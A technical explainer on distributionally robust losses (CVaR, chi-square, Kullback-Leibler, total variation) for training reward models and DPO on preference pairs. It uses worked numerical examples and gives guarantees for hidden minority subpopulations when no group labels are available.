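# Distributionally robust losses over preference pairs without group labels

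## Preference pairs and the average loss

In preference learning, a language model is trained on comparisons. A person or another model sees a prompt with two responses and marks one as better, and training makes responses like the marked one more likely. The usual objective is the average loss over all comparisons. A distributionally robust loss replaces that average with a worst case, the largest expected loss that any reweighting of the comparisons can produce within a stated limit on how far the weights may move. This is meant to protect kinds of comparison that are rare in the data and so count for little in the average. Several of these losses can be computed without recording which kind each comparison is, because they depend only on the loss on each comparison. Their weakness is that they can also give more weight to comparisons with a wrong preference label, which have high loss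 too.

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as preferred. Developers often pool pairs from crowdworkers, users of public chat sites and language models acting as judges. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 pairs from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. In some runs they mixed in pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

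### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state into the score. The quantity that matters for a preference pair is the margin

m = r(x, preferred response) - r(x, other response).

The margin is positive when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label, and negative when it reverses that order.

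The link between margins and labels is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) turns this into

P(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(-m)) = sigmoid(m),

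where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. For one pair this gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = -log sigmoid(m) = log(1 + exp(-m)).

A pair with margin zero has loss log 2, or about 0.693, which is the loss of a coin-flip prediction and a useful baseline. The average loss is the mean loss over all training pairs, and minimizing it is called empirical risk minimization. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt does not change it.

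### The same loss in direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the policy, written π) to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution of that second step. The best policy is the reference model tilted toward high scores:

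π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a margin that anyone can compute from the policy itself:

m = β [log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response - log(π/π_ref) for the other].

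Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the Bradley-Terry loss with this margin. For example, if β = 0.1, a common setting, and the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the other response by 10, the margin is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. When training starts from the reference model, every pair has margin zero and loss 0.693, so the initial losses can't be used to identify hard pairs. Any property of the loss as a function of m applies to both reward models and DPO.

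### Hard pairs already get larger gradients

Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives

d loss / dm = -exp(-m) / (1 + exp(-m)) = -sigmoid(-m).

By the chain rule, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the model's parameters is -sigmoid(-m) times the gradient of the margin. The factor sigmoid(-m) is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. It is near 0 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and near 1 for one that it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin. Gradient descent on the plain average therefore already gives more weight to hard pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

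A batch of five preference pairs serves as the running example:

| Margin m | Loss log(1 + exp(-m)) | Gradient factor sigmoid(-m) | Share of the summed factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 18% |
| -0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 | 29% |
| -2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 42% |

The mean loss is 0.765. The pair with margin -2 has a factor almost 19 times that of the pair with margin 3. (The actual gradients also depend on how strongly each margin responds to the parameters, which varies from pair to pair.)

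The emphasis on hard pairs is limited, however, because the factor never exceeds 1. Moving a pair from margin -2 to margin -10 raises its loss from 2.127 to 10 but its factor only from 0.881 to 1. Many easy pairs can also outweigh a few hard ones. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs belong to a common kind with margin 1.5 and 10 to a rare kind with margin -2. Each rare pair has almost five times the factor of a common one, yet the factors sum to 16.4 for the common pairs and 8.8 for the rare pairs. If the two kinds require opposite changes to the model, the model still changes in the direction the common pairs require.

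### What an average can hide

Suppose a tenth of the pairs are of such a rare kind. Model A has a loss of 0.30 on the common pairs and 1.20 on the rare ones, while Model B has 0.36 and 0.68.

- Average loss of A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.390
- Average loss of B: 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.392

A is slightly better than B on average, but on the rare pairs A is far worse than random guessing, while B is slightly better. When rare pairs make up 10% of the data, the average treats a 0.01 improvement on the common pairs as offsetting a 0.09 decline on the rare pairs.

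If the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart and has the capacity to fit both, longer training may close much of this gap, because the common pairs' gradient factors shrink as their margins grow. Longer training cannot close the gap when the two kinds of annotator want opposite answers and nothing in the input separates them. The margin is then m for the majority and -m for the minority, and the average loss is lowest at m = log 9, or about 2.2. At that optimum, the majority's loss is 0.105 and the minority's is 2.303, but the average is only 0.325.

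In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on two benchmarks, each arranged so that 15% of users held minority preferences. On Personal-LLM, overall accuracy was 83.2%, with 87.9% for the majority and 56.7% for the minority. On DSP, it was 71.7% overall, 78.8% for the majority and 31.5% for the minority, so the model ranked more than two thirds of the minority's pairs backwards. Two methods that learn a representation of each user were even less accurate for the Personal-LLM minority, at 50.3% and 34.0%. Because the imbalance was deliberate, these figures illustrate the mechanism more than they estimate how common it is.

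The same split appears in DPO training. According to *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), the margins of majority pairs rose during training, while those of minority pairs stayed negative and kept falling. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used naturally collected data, grouped annotators by education, and found that the smaller groups tended to have margins below the overall mean.

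Equal weighting can also neglect some kinds of content. Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Arena pairs with equal weights and tested it on comparisons from mathematics, science and coding. Its loss was 0.663, barely below the coin-flip value of 0.693. Training on the same pairs with weights tuned on a separate set of such comparisons lowered the loss to 0.557. Some of the original gap reflects a different labeling process in the test data, but the improvement means that the Arena pairs held useful information that equal weighting left unused.

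### Why group labels are often missing

A developer could compute the loss for each group if every pair were labeled by group, but such labels are often missing. Imai and colleagues note that Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has no demographic or subgroup annotations, whereas PRISM, a dataset built to study diverse values, has them for more than 1,500 annotators. Even good demographic records may miss the relevant division. Zhao and colleagues observe that nobody annotates how rare a user's preference pattern is, and this rarity need not follow any demographic line. People who want short answers, for instance, may be spread across every age and education group. Developers also can't always recover the pattern afterwards from repeated judgments, because, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out, often at most one user has scored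 a given pair.

When group labels exist, a developer can minimize the highest group loss, as Ramesh, Hu and colleagues did in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). Without labels, a neglected kind of pair forms a hidden subpopulation, and the loss on individual pairs is the main clue to which pairs belong to it.

### Three reasons for a high loss

A pair can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare kind that the model has not learned, because its label is wrong, or because competent people disagree about it.

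For pairs of the rare kind, the label is right and the model is wrong. The minority users in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues are an example, and one would want to give their pairs more weight.

A mislabeled pair is one whose recorded preference is the reverse of the intended one. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists misclicks, inattention and misunderstood instructions among the causes, and cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. The rate seems to vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF (the Anthropic dataset) and 48% of SHP. The last two figures probably include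 many pairs that are merely hard to predict or open to dispute, since labels with a 48% error rate would be little better than coin flips.

Annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgments in two datasets where several annotators compared each pair. It reports diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements had to do with matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators could choose either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one without making a mistake. Better annotators may not settle such cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports repeated cases in which even trained annotators could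 not confidently pick the better response.

Training also cannot remove all the loss on a disputed pair. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% the other, the best single margin is log 1.5, about 0.41, which gives a loss of 0.51 on the majority's labels and 0.92 on the minority's. In practice, models tend to predict larger margins than this. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models predicted about as decisive a preference on disputed pairs as on those where annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. If an annotator then prefers the other response, the resulting pair has a clearly negative margin, much as it would after a misclick.

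Checking the pairs with a second model is of limited help. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored public datasets with an independent reward model, which rated the rejected response higher in a non-negligible number of cases, though less often for code, where faults are easier to spot. Such a pair may have a bad label, or it may be of a kind that the second model has not learned either. In the running batch, the pair with margin -2 has a loss of 2.127 whichever of the three explanations is true. It should get more weight if it is rare, no weight or a reversed label if it is mislabeled, and a margin near zero if annotators are evenly split. Worst-case weights depend only on the loss, so they treat all three cases alike.

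## Worst-case weights over pairs

The average loss gives each of the n training pairs the weight 1/n. A distributionally robust loss allows other weights. Write loss_i for the Bradley-Terry loss of pair i and q_i for its weight, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The objective is then

minimize over models [ maximum over permitted q of (q_1 loss_1 + ... + q_n loss_n) ].

This is usually described as a game between a learner, who picks the model, and an imagined adversary, who sees the resulting losses and picks the permitted weights that maximize the total. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train reward models on this objective and apply the same idea to DPO. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) puts the weights on prompts instead of pairs, which leaves the comparisons within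 each prompt as they were and changes only which prompts the training concentrates on.

If every set of weights were permitted, the adversary would put everything on the single worst pair, and the learner would minimize the maximum loss. If only equal weights were permitted, the objective would be the average loss. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, describe the distributionally robust approach as a compromise between these extremes, and note that minimizing the maximum loss can be too conservative and therefore costly. The compromise depends on a divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from equal, and on a radius that limits it. Most of the divergences used here have the form

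D(q) = (1/n) × [φ(n q_1) + ... + φ(n q_n)],

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The quantity n q_i is the relative weight of pair i. It is 1 under the average loss, and 2 if the pair counts double.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the learner's gradient is the sum of the pairs' own gradients, each multiplied by its worst-case weight, with the weights treated as constants. The choice of divergence therefore affects training only through the weights, and each of the four common choices gives a different rule for them.

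### CVaR: equal weight on the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α caps each pair's weight q_i at 1/(αn). At α = 0.4, no pair can have more than 2.5 times its weight in the ordinary average. Because the weighted loss is linear in the weights, the adversary assigns the maximum weight to the pair with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the weights sum to one. The fraction α of pairs with the highest losses then share the weight equally, and the rest get none. CVaR is the average loss over that fraction, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) note in *Just Train Twice*.

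In the running batch of five pairs, with losses 0.049, 0.201, 0.474, 0.974 and 2.127, the cap at α = 0.4 is 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5. The two hardest pairs get 0.5 each, and the CVaR is (0.974 + 2.127)/2 = 1.55, about twice the mean of 0.765. When αn is not a whole number, the last pair to receive weight gets the remainder. At α = 0.3 the cap is 2/3, so the hardest pair gets 2/3, the second hardest gets 1/3, and the CVaR is 1.74.

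The same number has a second expression, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/(αn)) × sum of (loss_i - η)+ ],

where (x)+ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the dual of the adversary's problem, meaning a minimization with the same optimal value as the original maximization. The proof is short. Because the weights sum to one, the adversary's total equals η plus the sum of q_i (loss_i - η), for any number η. Dropping the negative terms and raising every other weight to the cap can only increase this, which gives the expression in brackets. The two sides are equal when every pair above η is at the cap and every pair below it has weight zero, which is what the adversary does if η separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

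On the batch at α = 0.4, the bracket is 1.69 at η = 0.2, 1.55 at η = 0.6, and 1.81 at η = 1.5. The minimum is 1.55, which any η between 0.474 and 0.974 gives. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (Soma and Yoshida, 2020) defines the threshold η as the (1 - α) quantile of the losses, also known as the value at risk.

The dual is again an average over pairs, so the learner can minimize it over the model and η together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without ranking the whole dataset. A pair whose loss is below η has zero gradient, so three of the five pairs in the example don't contribute to the model's update at that step. The weight also jumps from 0 to the cap as a loss crosses η. To get a smooth objective, Soma and Yoshida replace (x)+ with ε log(1 + exp(x/ε)), which changes the CVaR by a small amount that they control through ε. This function has the same shape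 as the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Chi-square: weight in proportion to the excess loss

The chi-square divergence charges the adversary for the squared distance of each relative weight from 1:

D(q) = (1/(2n)) × sum of (n q_i - 1)².

Suppose the adversary maximizes the expected loss minus λ times this divergence. Moving a little weight onto pair i gains loss_i and costs λ(n q_i - 1). At the optimum the gain minus the cost is the same for every pair with positive weight, so n q_i is a linear function of the loss. Collecting the constants into a threshold η gives

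n q_i = (loss_i - η)+ / λ.

A pair has weight zero if its loss is below the threshold, and otherwise its weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds the threshold. The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to one.

With η = 0.4, the excesses in the batch are 0, 0, 0.074, 0.574 and 1.727. Dividing each by their sum, 2.375, gives weights of 0, 0, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.73. The expected loss under these weights is 1.80. These weights are the worst case for a radius of 0.97, or for a penalty of λ = 0.475, which is the mean excess.

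In practice, one sets the radius or the penalty and solves for η. For the penalized version, Levy and colleagues sort the losses and compute η directly as the mean of the k largest minus λn/k, where k is chosen so that η falls between the k-th largest loss and the next largest. For λ = 0.475 and k = 3, the mean of the three largest losses is 1.192 and λn/k is 0.792, so η = 0.4, which lies between the third largest loss, 0.474, and the fourth, 0.201.

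For a fixed radius ρ the dual is

minimum over η of [ η + sqrt(1 + 2ρ) × sqrt(mean of (loss_i - η)+²) ].

The argument resembles the one for CVaR. The adversary's total is at most η plus the sum of q_i (loss_i - η)+. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(n Σ q_i²) times the root mean square of the excesses (loss_i - η)+. The radius limits n Σ q_i² to 1 + 2ρ. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality exactly when the weights are proportional to the excesses, so the dual also gives the adversary's rule for weighting pairs. In the batch, the bound is 0.4 + 1.715 × 0.815 = 1.80.

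When the radius ρ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the dual reduces to the mean loss plus sqrt(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. The batch has a standard deviation of 0.75, so a radius of 0.1 gives 0.765 + 0.447 × 0.75 = 1.10. Levy and colleagues derive a similar result for the penalized version, which equals the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2λ when λ is large enough. In both cases, chi-square training is average-loss training with a penalty for uneven losses. For this batch, the penalized result holds once λ exceeds 0.716, the distance from the mean loss to the smallest one.

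### Kullback-Leibler: exponential weights

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights is the sum of q_i log(n q_i). Here the extra cost of moving weight onto pair i is λ(log(n q_i) + 1), so equalizing gain and cost makes the logarithm of the weight linear in the loss:

q_i = exp(loss_i/λ) / sum of exp(loss_j/λ).

These are the exponential weights, and λ is the temperature. Every pair gets a positive weight. With λ = 1, the weights in the batch are 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.56, and the expected loss is 1.44. The result is sensitive to the temperature, as the hardest pair gets a weight of 0.37 at λ = 2 and 0.85 at λ = 0.5.

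The Bradley-Terry loss is -log of the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so exp(loss_i/λ) is that probability raised to the power -1/λ. At λ = 1, a pair whose label has probability 0.05 under the model gets ten times the weight of a pair whose label has probability 0.5.

The dual for a ball of radius r is

minimum over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ log(mean of exp(loss_i/λ)) ].

The second term, the log-mean-exp, is the largest value the adversary can reach when each unit of divergence subtracts λ from the expected loss and the divergence has no limit. Any other weights q fall short of this maximum by λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the exponential weights, which is never negative. Within a ball of radius r, the expected loss therefore exceeds the log-mean-exp term by at most λr, and minimizing over λ makes the bound exact. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their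 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the underlying identity to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). In finance, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is called entropic value at risk. In the batch, the exponential weights at λ = 1 have a divergence of 0.347 from equal weights, and adding this to the log-mean-exp of 1.093 gives their expected loss of 1.44.

When the losses follow a normal distribution, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case over a Kullback-Leibler ball is the mean plus sqrt(2r) times the standard deviation, the same expression as for a small chi-square ball. The five losses in the batch are far from normal, but the two worst cases are still close at a radius of 0.1, with 1.12 for Kullback-Leibler and 1.10 for chi-square. They differ more at larger radii, where the shape of the upper tail matters.

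Levy and colleagues also define a hybrid that keeps the exponential weights but caps them as CVaR does. With λ = 1 and α = 0.4, the weight on the hardest pair in the batch falls from 0.56 to the cap of 0.5, and the other four pairs split the remaining 0.5 in the same proportions as before. The hybrid's value is never above the CVaR and is at most λ log(1/α) below it.

### Total variation: moving mass to one pair

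The total variation distance is half the sum of |q_i - 1/n|, which is the amount of weight that has to move to turn equal weights into q. Moving a unit of weight from one pair to another raises the expected loss by the difference between their losses, so the adversary takes weight from the easiest pairs first and gives it all to the hardest. In the batch, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move all of the easiest pair's weight to the hardest, so the weights become 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the expected loss is 1.18. With a radius of 0.3, the adversary also moves half of the second-easiest pair's weight, and the hardest pair's weight becomes 0.5.

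Kuhn and colleagues prove the general formula. For radius r, the worst case is

r × (maximum loss) + (1 - r) × (CVaR at level 1 - r).

The CVaR term is the average over the pairs that keep their weight, so in the batch the formula gives 0.2 × 2.127 + 0.8 × 0.944 = 1.18. One sentence in the survey describes the weight that moves as coming from high-loss outcomes, but in the proof it comes from low-loss ones. When the radius r is too small to remove all the weight from the easiest pair, the worst case is the mean plus r times the range of the losses, so only the easiest and hardest pairs affect the size of the increase. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives this result for general starting weights.

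The formula requires restricting the total variation ball to distributions over the training pairs. Otherwise, the ball includes distributions that put weight on pairs absent from the data, and the maximum runs over every conceivable preference pair. Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls need no such restriction, because their divergences are infinite for any distribution that puts weight outside the training pairs.

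In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a total variation radius of 0.2 gives the hardest pair about 20,000 times its weight in the average loss, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 never gives any pair more than five times its weight. If the hardest pair is a misclick, a fifth of the total weight in the total variation objective goes to that error. Mandal and colleagues, who mainly use total variation, solve for the weights within each minibatch, so the extra weight goes to the hardest pair of each batch.

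### How fast each weight grows with the loss

The settings behind the weights above are not comparable, because a CVaR level, a threshold, a temperature and a radius measure different things. For a fairer comparison, the table uses settings that give the hardest pair a weight of 0.5 under each objective. These are α = 0.4 for CVaR, η = -0.14 for chi-square, λ = 1.19 for Kullback-Leibler and a radius of 0.3 for total variation.

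| Loss | Average | CVaR | Chi-square | Kullback-Leibler | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.201 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.474 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.974 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.127 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The objectives distribute the remaining half of the weight differently. CVaR puts it all on the second-hardest pair. Chi-square spreads it so that weight rises linearly with loss. Kullback-Leibler leaves more on the easy pairs because its weights stay fairly flat until the loss is large. Total variation does not change the weights in the middle of the batch.

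The weights differ more for pairs with large losses. Pairs with margins of -2 and -6 have losses of 2.13 and 6.00. CVaR gives them equal weight if both losses are above its threshold. Chi-square with η = 0.4 gives the second pair 3.2 times the weight of the first, and Kullback-Leibler with λ = 1 gives it 48 times the weight. A badly misranked pair with margin m has a loss close to -m, so each further unit of negative margin multiplies its Kullback-Leibler weight by about exp(1/λ), with no upper limit on the ratio between two pairs' weights. Total variation increases the weight of only the hardest pair.

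These weights multiply the gradient factor sigmoid(-m). Under the average loss, the pair with margin -2 contributes 42% of the summed factors. Its share rises to 59% under CVaR at 0.4, 60% under total variation at 0.2, 75% under Kullback-Leibler at λ = 1 and 80% under chi-square with η = 0.4. For Kullback-Leibler at λ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1 + exp(-m) and the factor is exp(-m)/(1 + exp(-m)), so their product is proportional to exp(-m). The Bradley-Terry loss caps each pair's factor at 1, but exp(-m) has no upper bound, so only the normalization of the weights limits the total.

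### Limits, constraints and penalties

Each objective runs from the average loss to the maximum loss as its setting changes. For n pairs with one clear hardest pair, the end points are these:

| Objective | Relative weight n q_i | Average loss at | Maximum loss at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 1/α above η, 0 below | α = 1 | α ≤ 1/n |
| Chi-square | (loss_i - η)+ / λ | ρ = 0 | ρ ≥ (n - 1)/2 |
| Kullback-Leibler | proportional to exp(loss_i/λ) | r = 0 | r ≥ log n |
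| Total variation | 0 for the easiest, 1 in the middle, the rest on the hardest | r = 0 | r ≥ 1 - 1/n |

With 100,000 pairs, the maximum loss corresponds to a chi-square radius of about 50,000, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 11.5 and a total variation radius of 0.99999. A radius of 1 is therefore mild for the chi-square set but gives the maximum loss for the total variation set.

The papers use different conventions. Levy and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues include the factor 1/2 in the chi-square divergence, while Kuhn and colleagues and Grechuk and colleagues leave it out, which changes the example's radius from 0.97 to 1.94. Grechuk and colleagues also write the CVaR level as 1 - α and use twice the total variation radius. Anyone copying a setting from one paper into another's code has to check which convention it follows.

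There are also two ways to limit the adversary. In the constrained form, the divergence may not exceed a radius. The penalized form allows any divergence but subtracts λ times the divergence from the expected loss. For a given set of losses, each radius too small to put all the weight on the maximum loss corresponds to some λ with the same worst-case weights. (CVaR has no separate penalized form, since a weight is either within the cap or not.) The objective values differ even when the weights agree. In the Kullback-Leibler example, the constrained objective is 1.44 and the penalized one is 1.09.

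The two forms behave differently as the losses change during training. If every loss in the batch halves, the worst-case weights under a fixed radius don't change, because scaling all the losses does not affect which permitted weights are worst. Under a fixed temperature of 1, the exponential weights flatten, and the hardest pair's weight drops from 0.56 to 0.37. A fixed radius thus keeps the same emphasis on the hardest pairs however small the differences between losses become, while a fixed penalty puts less emphasis on them as the losses even out and more if a few losses grow. At the start of DPO, where every pair has a loss of 0.693, a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler penalty gives equal weights. Under a constraint, all permitted weights give the same total loss, so the weights used depend on how the code breaks ties.

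## How small a hidden subpopulation each objective protects

A developer may suspect that the model does badly on some kind of pair without knowing which pairs those are. The worst-case objectives still give an upper limit on the mean loss for those pairs, if they make up a large enough share of the data.

### The CVaR guarantee

For any set of training pairs that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the mean loss over that set is at most the CVaR at level α.

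The mean loss over S is the expected loss under weights of 1/(sn) on each pair in S and zero on every other pair. Because s is at least α, these weights don't exceed the CVaR cap of 1/(αn), so the adversary can choose them. The CVaR is the largest expected loss over all the weights the adversary can choose, so it is at least the mean loss over S.

Suppose the pairs with margins 1.5 and -2 in the running batch come from one unrecorded kind of annotator. They make up 0.4 of the batch, and their mean loss is 1.16, below the CVaR of 1.55. If the pairs with margins -0.5 and -2 came from that kind of annotator instead, their mean loss would equal the CVaR, so no bound smaller than the CVaR can hold for every set of that size.

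The argument needs no group labels because it doesn't depend on which pairs belong to S. It holds for every sufficiently large subset, so the developer doesn't need to know which one matters. It also holds when membership is probabilistic, for instance when either of two kinds of annotator could have produced a pair. The developer has to supply only α, a guess at the share of the smallest group worth protecting.

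The average loss also bounds the mean loss over S, but less tightly. Since losses are never negative, the mean loss over S is at most the average loss divided by s, which is 0.765/0.4 = 1.91 in the batch. For subpopulations smaller than α, the mean loss is at most α/s times the CVaR, so a subpopulation of size α/2 can have a mean loss of up to twice the CVaR.

These bounds apply only to the pairs used to compute the CVaR. A model that memorizes its training labels has a small CVaR on the training pairs, regardless of how it does on new pairs. Computing the CVaR on held-out pairs gives the corresponding bound for those pairs, also without group labels.

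### The radius each ball needs

The same proof works for the other three sets if the ball is large enough to contain the equal weights on S. At share α, those weights give a fraction α of the pairs the relative weight 1/α and the rest zero, so their divergence from the training data is

D = α φ(1/α) + (1 - α) φ(0).

For each divergence this gives:

- Total variation, with φ(t) = |t - 1|/2: D = 1 - α.
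- Kullback-Leibler, with φ(t) = t log t: D = log(1/α).
- Chi-square, with φ(t) = (t - 1)²/2: D = (1/α)[(1 - α)² + α(1 - α)]/2 = (1/α - 1)/2.

Larger subpopulations need smaller radii, so a ball that covers subpopulations of share α also covers all larger ones. A ball with a smaller radius would not cover every subpopulation of share α. If a model had loss 1 on a subpopulation S of that share and 0 elsewhere, the worst-case loss over the smaller ball would be below 1.

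| Smallest share protected | CVaR level | Total variation radius | Kullback-Leibler radius | Chi-square radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 4.5 |

Conversely, a total variation radius r protects subpopulations with a share of at least 1 - r, a Kullback-Leibler radius r protects those with at least exp(-r), and a chi-square radius ρ protects those with at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). At a radius of 0.2, these minimum shares are 80%, 82% and 71%. The reward models of Mandal and colleagues did best at a total variation radius of 0.2 and worse at larger ones. At that radius, the guarantee covers only subpopulations that make up at least 80% of the data, which excludes every minority. The loss of a subpopulation with a 10% share is limited only to 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 3.3, times the worst-case loss. It is therefore hard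 to credit the improvement to this guarantee.

Objectives that protect the same share can differ in how conservative they are. When each is set to protect shares of 40%, the worst-case loss on the batch is 1.55 for CVaR, 1.68 for chi-square, 1.86 for Kullback-Leibler and 1.90 for total variation. CVaR is lowest because it permits only mixtures of equal weights on subsets of share α, while the balls contain those mixtures and other weights. The difference is much greater in a large dataset. With 100,000 pairs and a protected share of 20%, CVaR can put at most 0.005% of the total weight on one pair, chi-square about 0.6% and Kullback-Leibler about 18%. Total variation always puts 80% on the hardest pair, which makes it a poor choice for small subpopulations.

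### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) arrived at the chi-square version of the guarantee because they were worried about services that developers retrain on their own users' data. In their model, a group's size in the next round is the number of its users who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers, and fewer users stay when the group's loss is high. A badly served group therefore shrinks, counts for less in the average loss at the next retraining, and is served even worse.

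Starting from equal treatment does not prevent this. Suppose a model outputs one number, half the users want -1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared error, and a fraction exp(-loss) of the users stays each round. The output 0 treats both groups alike. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the output that minimizes the average loss moves toward what that group wants, more of its members stay, and its lead grows by about 10% per round at first. The balanced point is also unstable according to the paper's analysis.

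Their remedy is to minimize the chi-square worst case in every round. They prove that a group with share α has a mean loss no higher than the worst case over a ball of radius (1/α - 1)². Their chi-square divergence omits the factor 1/2, so in the convention used here the radius is (1/α - 1)²/2. This gives 8 for a 20% share and 40.5 for a 10% share, compared with 2 and 4.5 in the table above. The difference comes from a shortcut in the proof, which replaces every pair's squared deviation with (1/α - 1)², although only a fraction α of the pairs have a squared deviation of that size and the rest have a squared deviation of 1. A developer who uses the published radius for a 20% group protects every subset down to 5.9%, so the objective is more pessimistic than necessary. The two formulas agree at a share of 50%. Above that the published radius is too small, though developers are rarely concerned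 with protecting a majority.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same radius and adds that the worst group loss is at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-square worst case. *Contextures* (2025) restates the bound only for smallest shares up to about 36.8%, which avoids the failure above 50%.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation and with people. The simulation had two groups of users and a linear classifier, and each user left with a probability equal to their group's error rate. One classifier served both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right half the time on the other group. Under average-loss training, the minority group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Chi-square training, with the threshold η set for a smallest group share of 20%, kept the minority group's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the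 minority was 1% of the data, its accuracy stayed at 75%.

For the second test, the researchers trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in varying proportions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped tweets in one of the dialects with the help of a predictor and then rated the predictor. The researchers used the resulting 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. Chi-square training raised median minority satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority. The evidence is suggestive at best for real services, because the workers were stand-ins for the dialect groups and the later rounds were simulated. The researchers also attributed part of the gain to workers liking completed slang more than completed common words,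 a preference the training loss does not measure.

### Why the bound is loose

Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loose when a group has a low average loss but some members with high losses. In the earlier comparison, Model A had a loss of 0.30 on common pairs and 1.20 on the rare tenth, while Model B had 0.36 and 0.68. If losses are uniform within each kind, CVaR at 10% is 1.20 for A and 0.68 for B, so choosing the model with the lower CVaR selects B, which serves the rare kind better.

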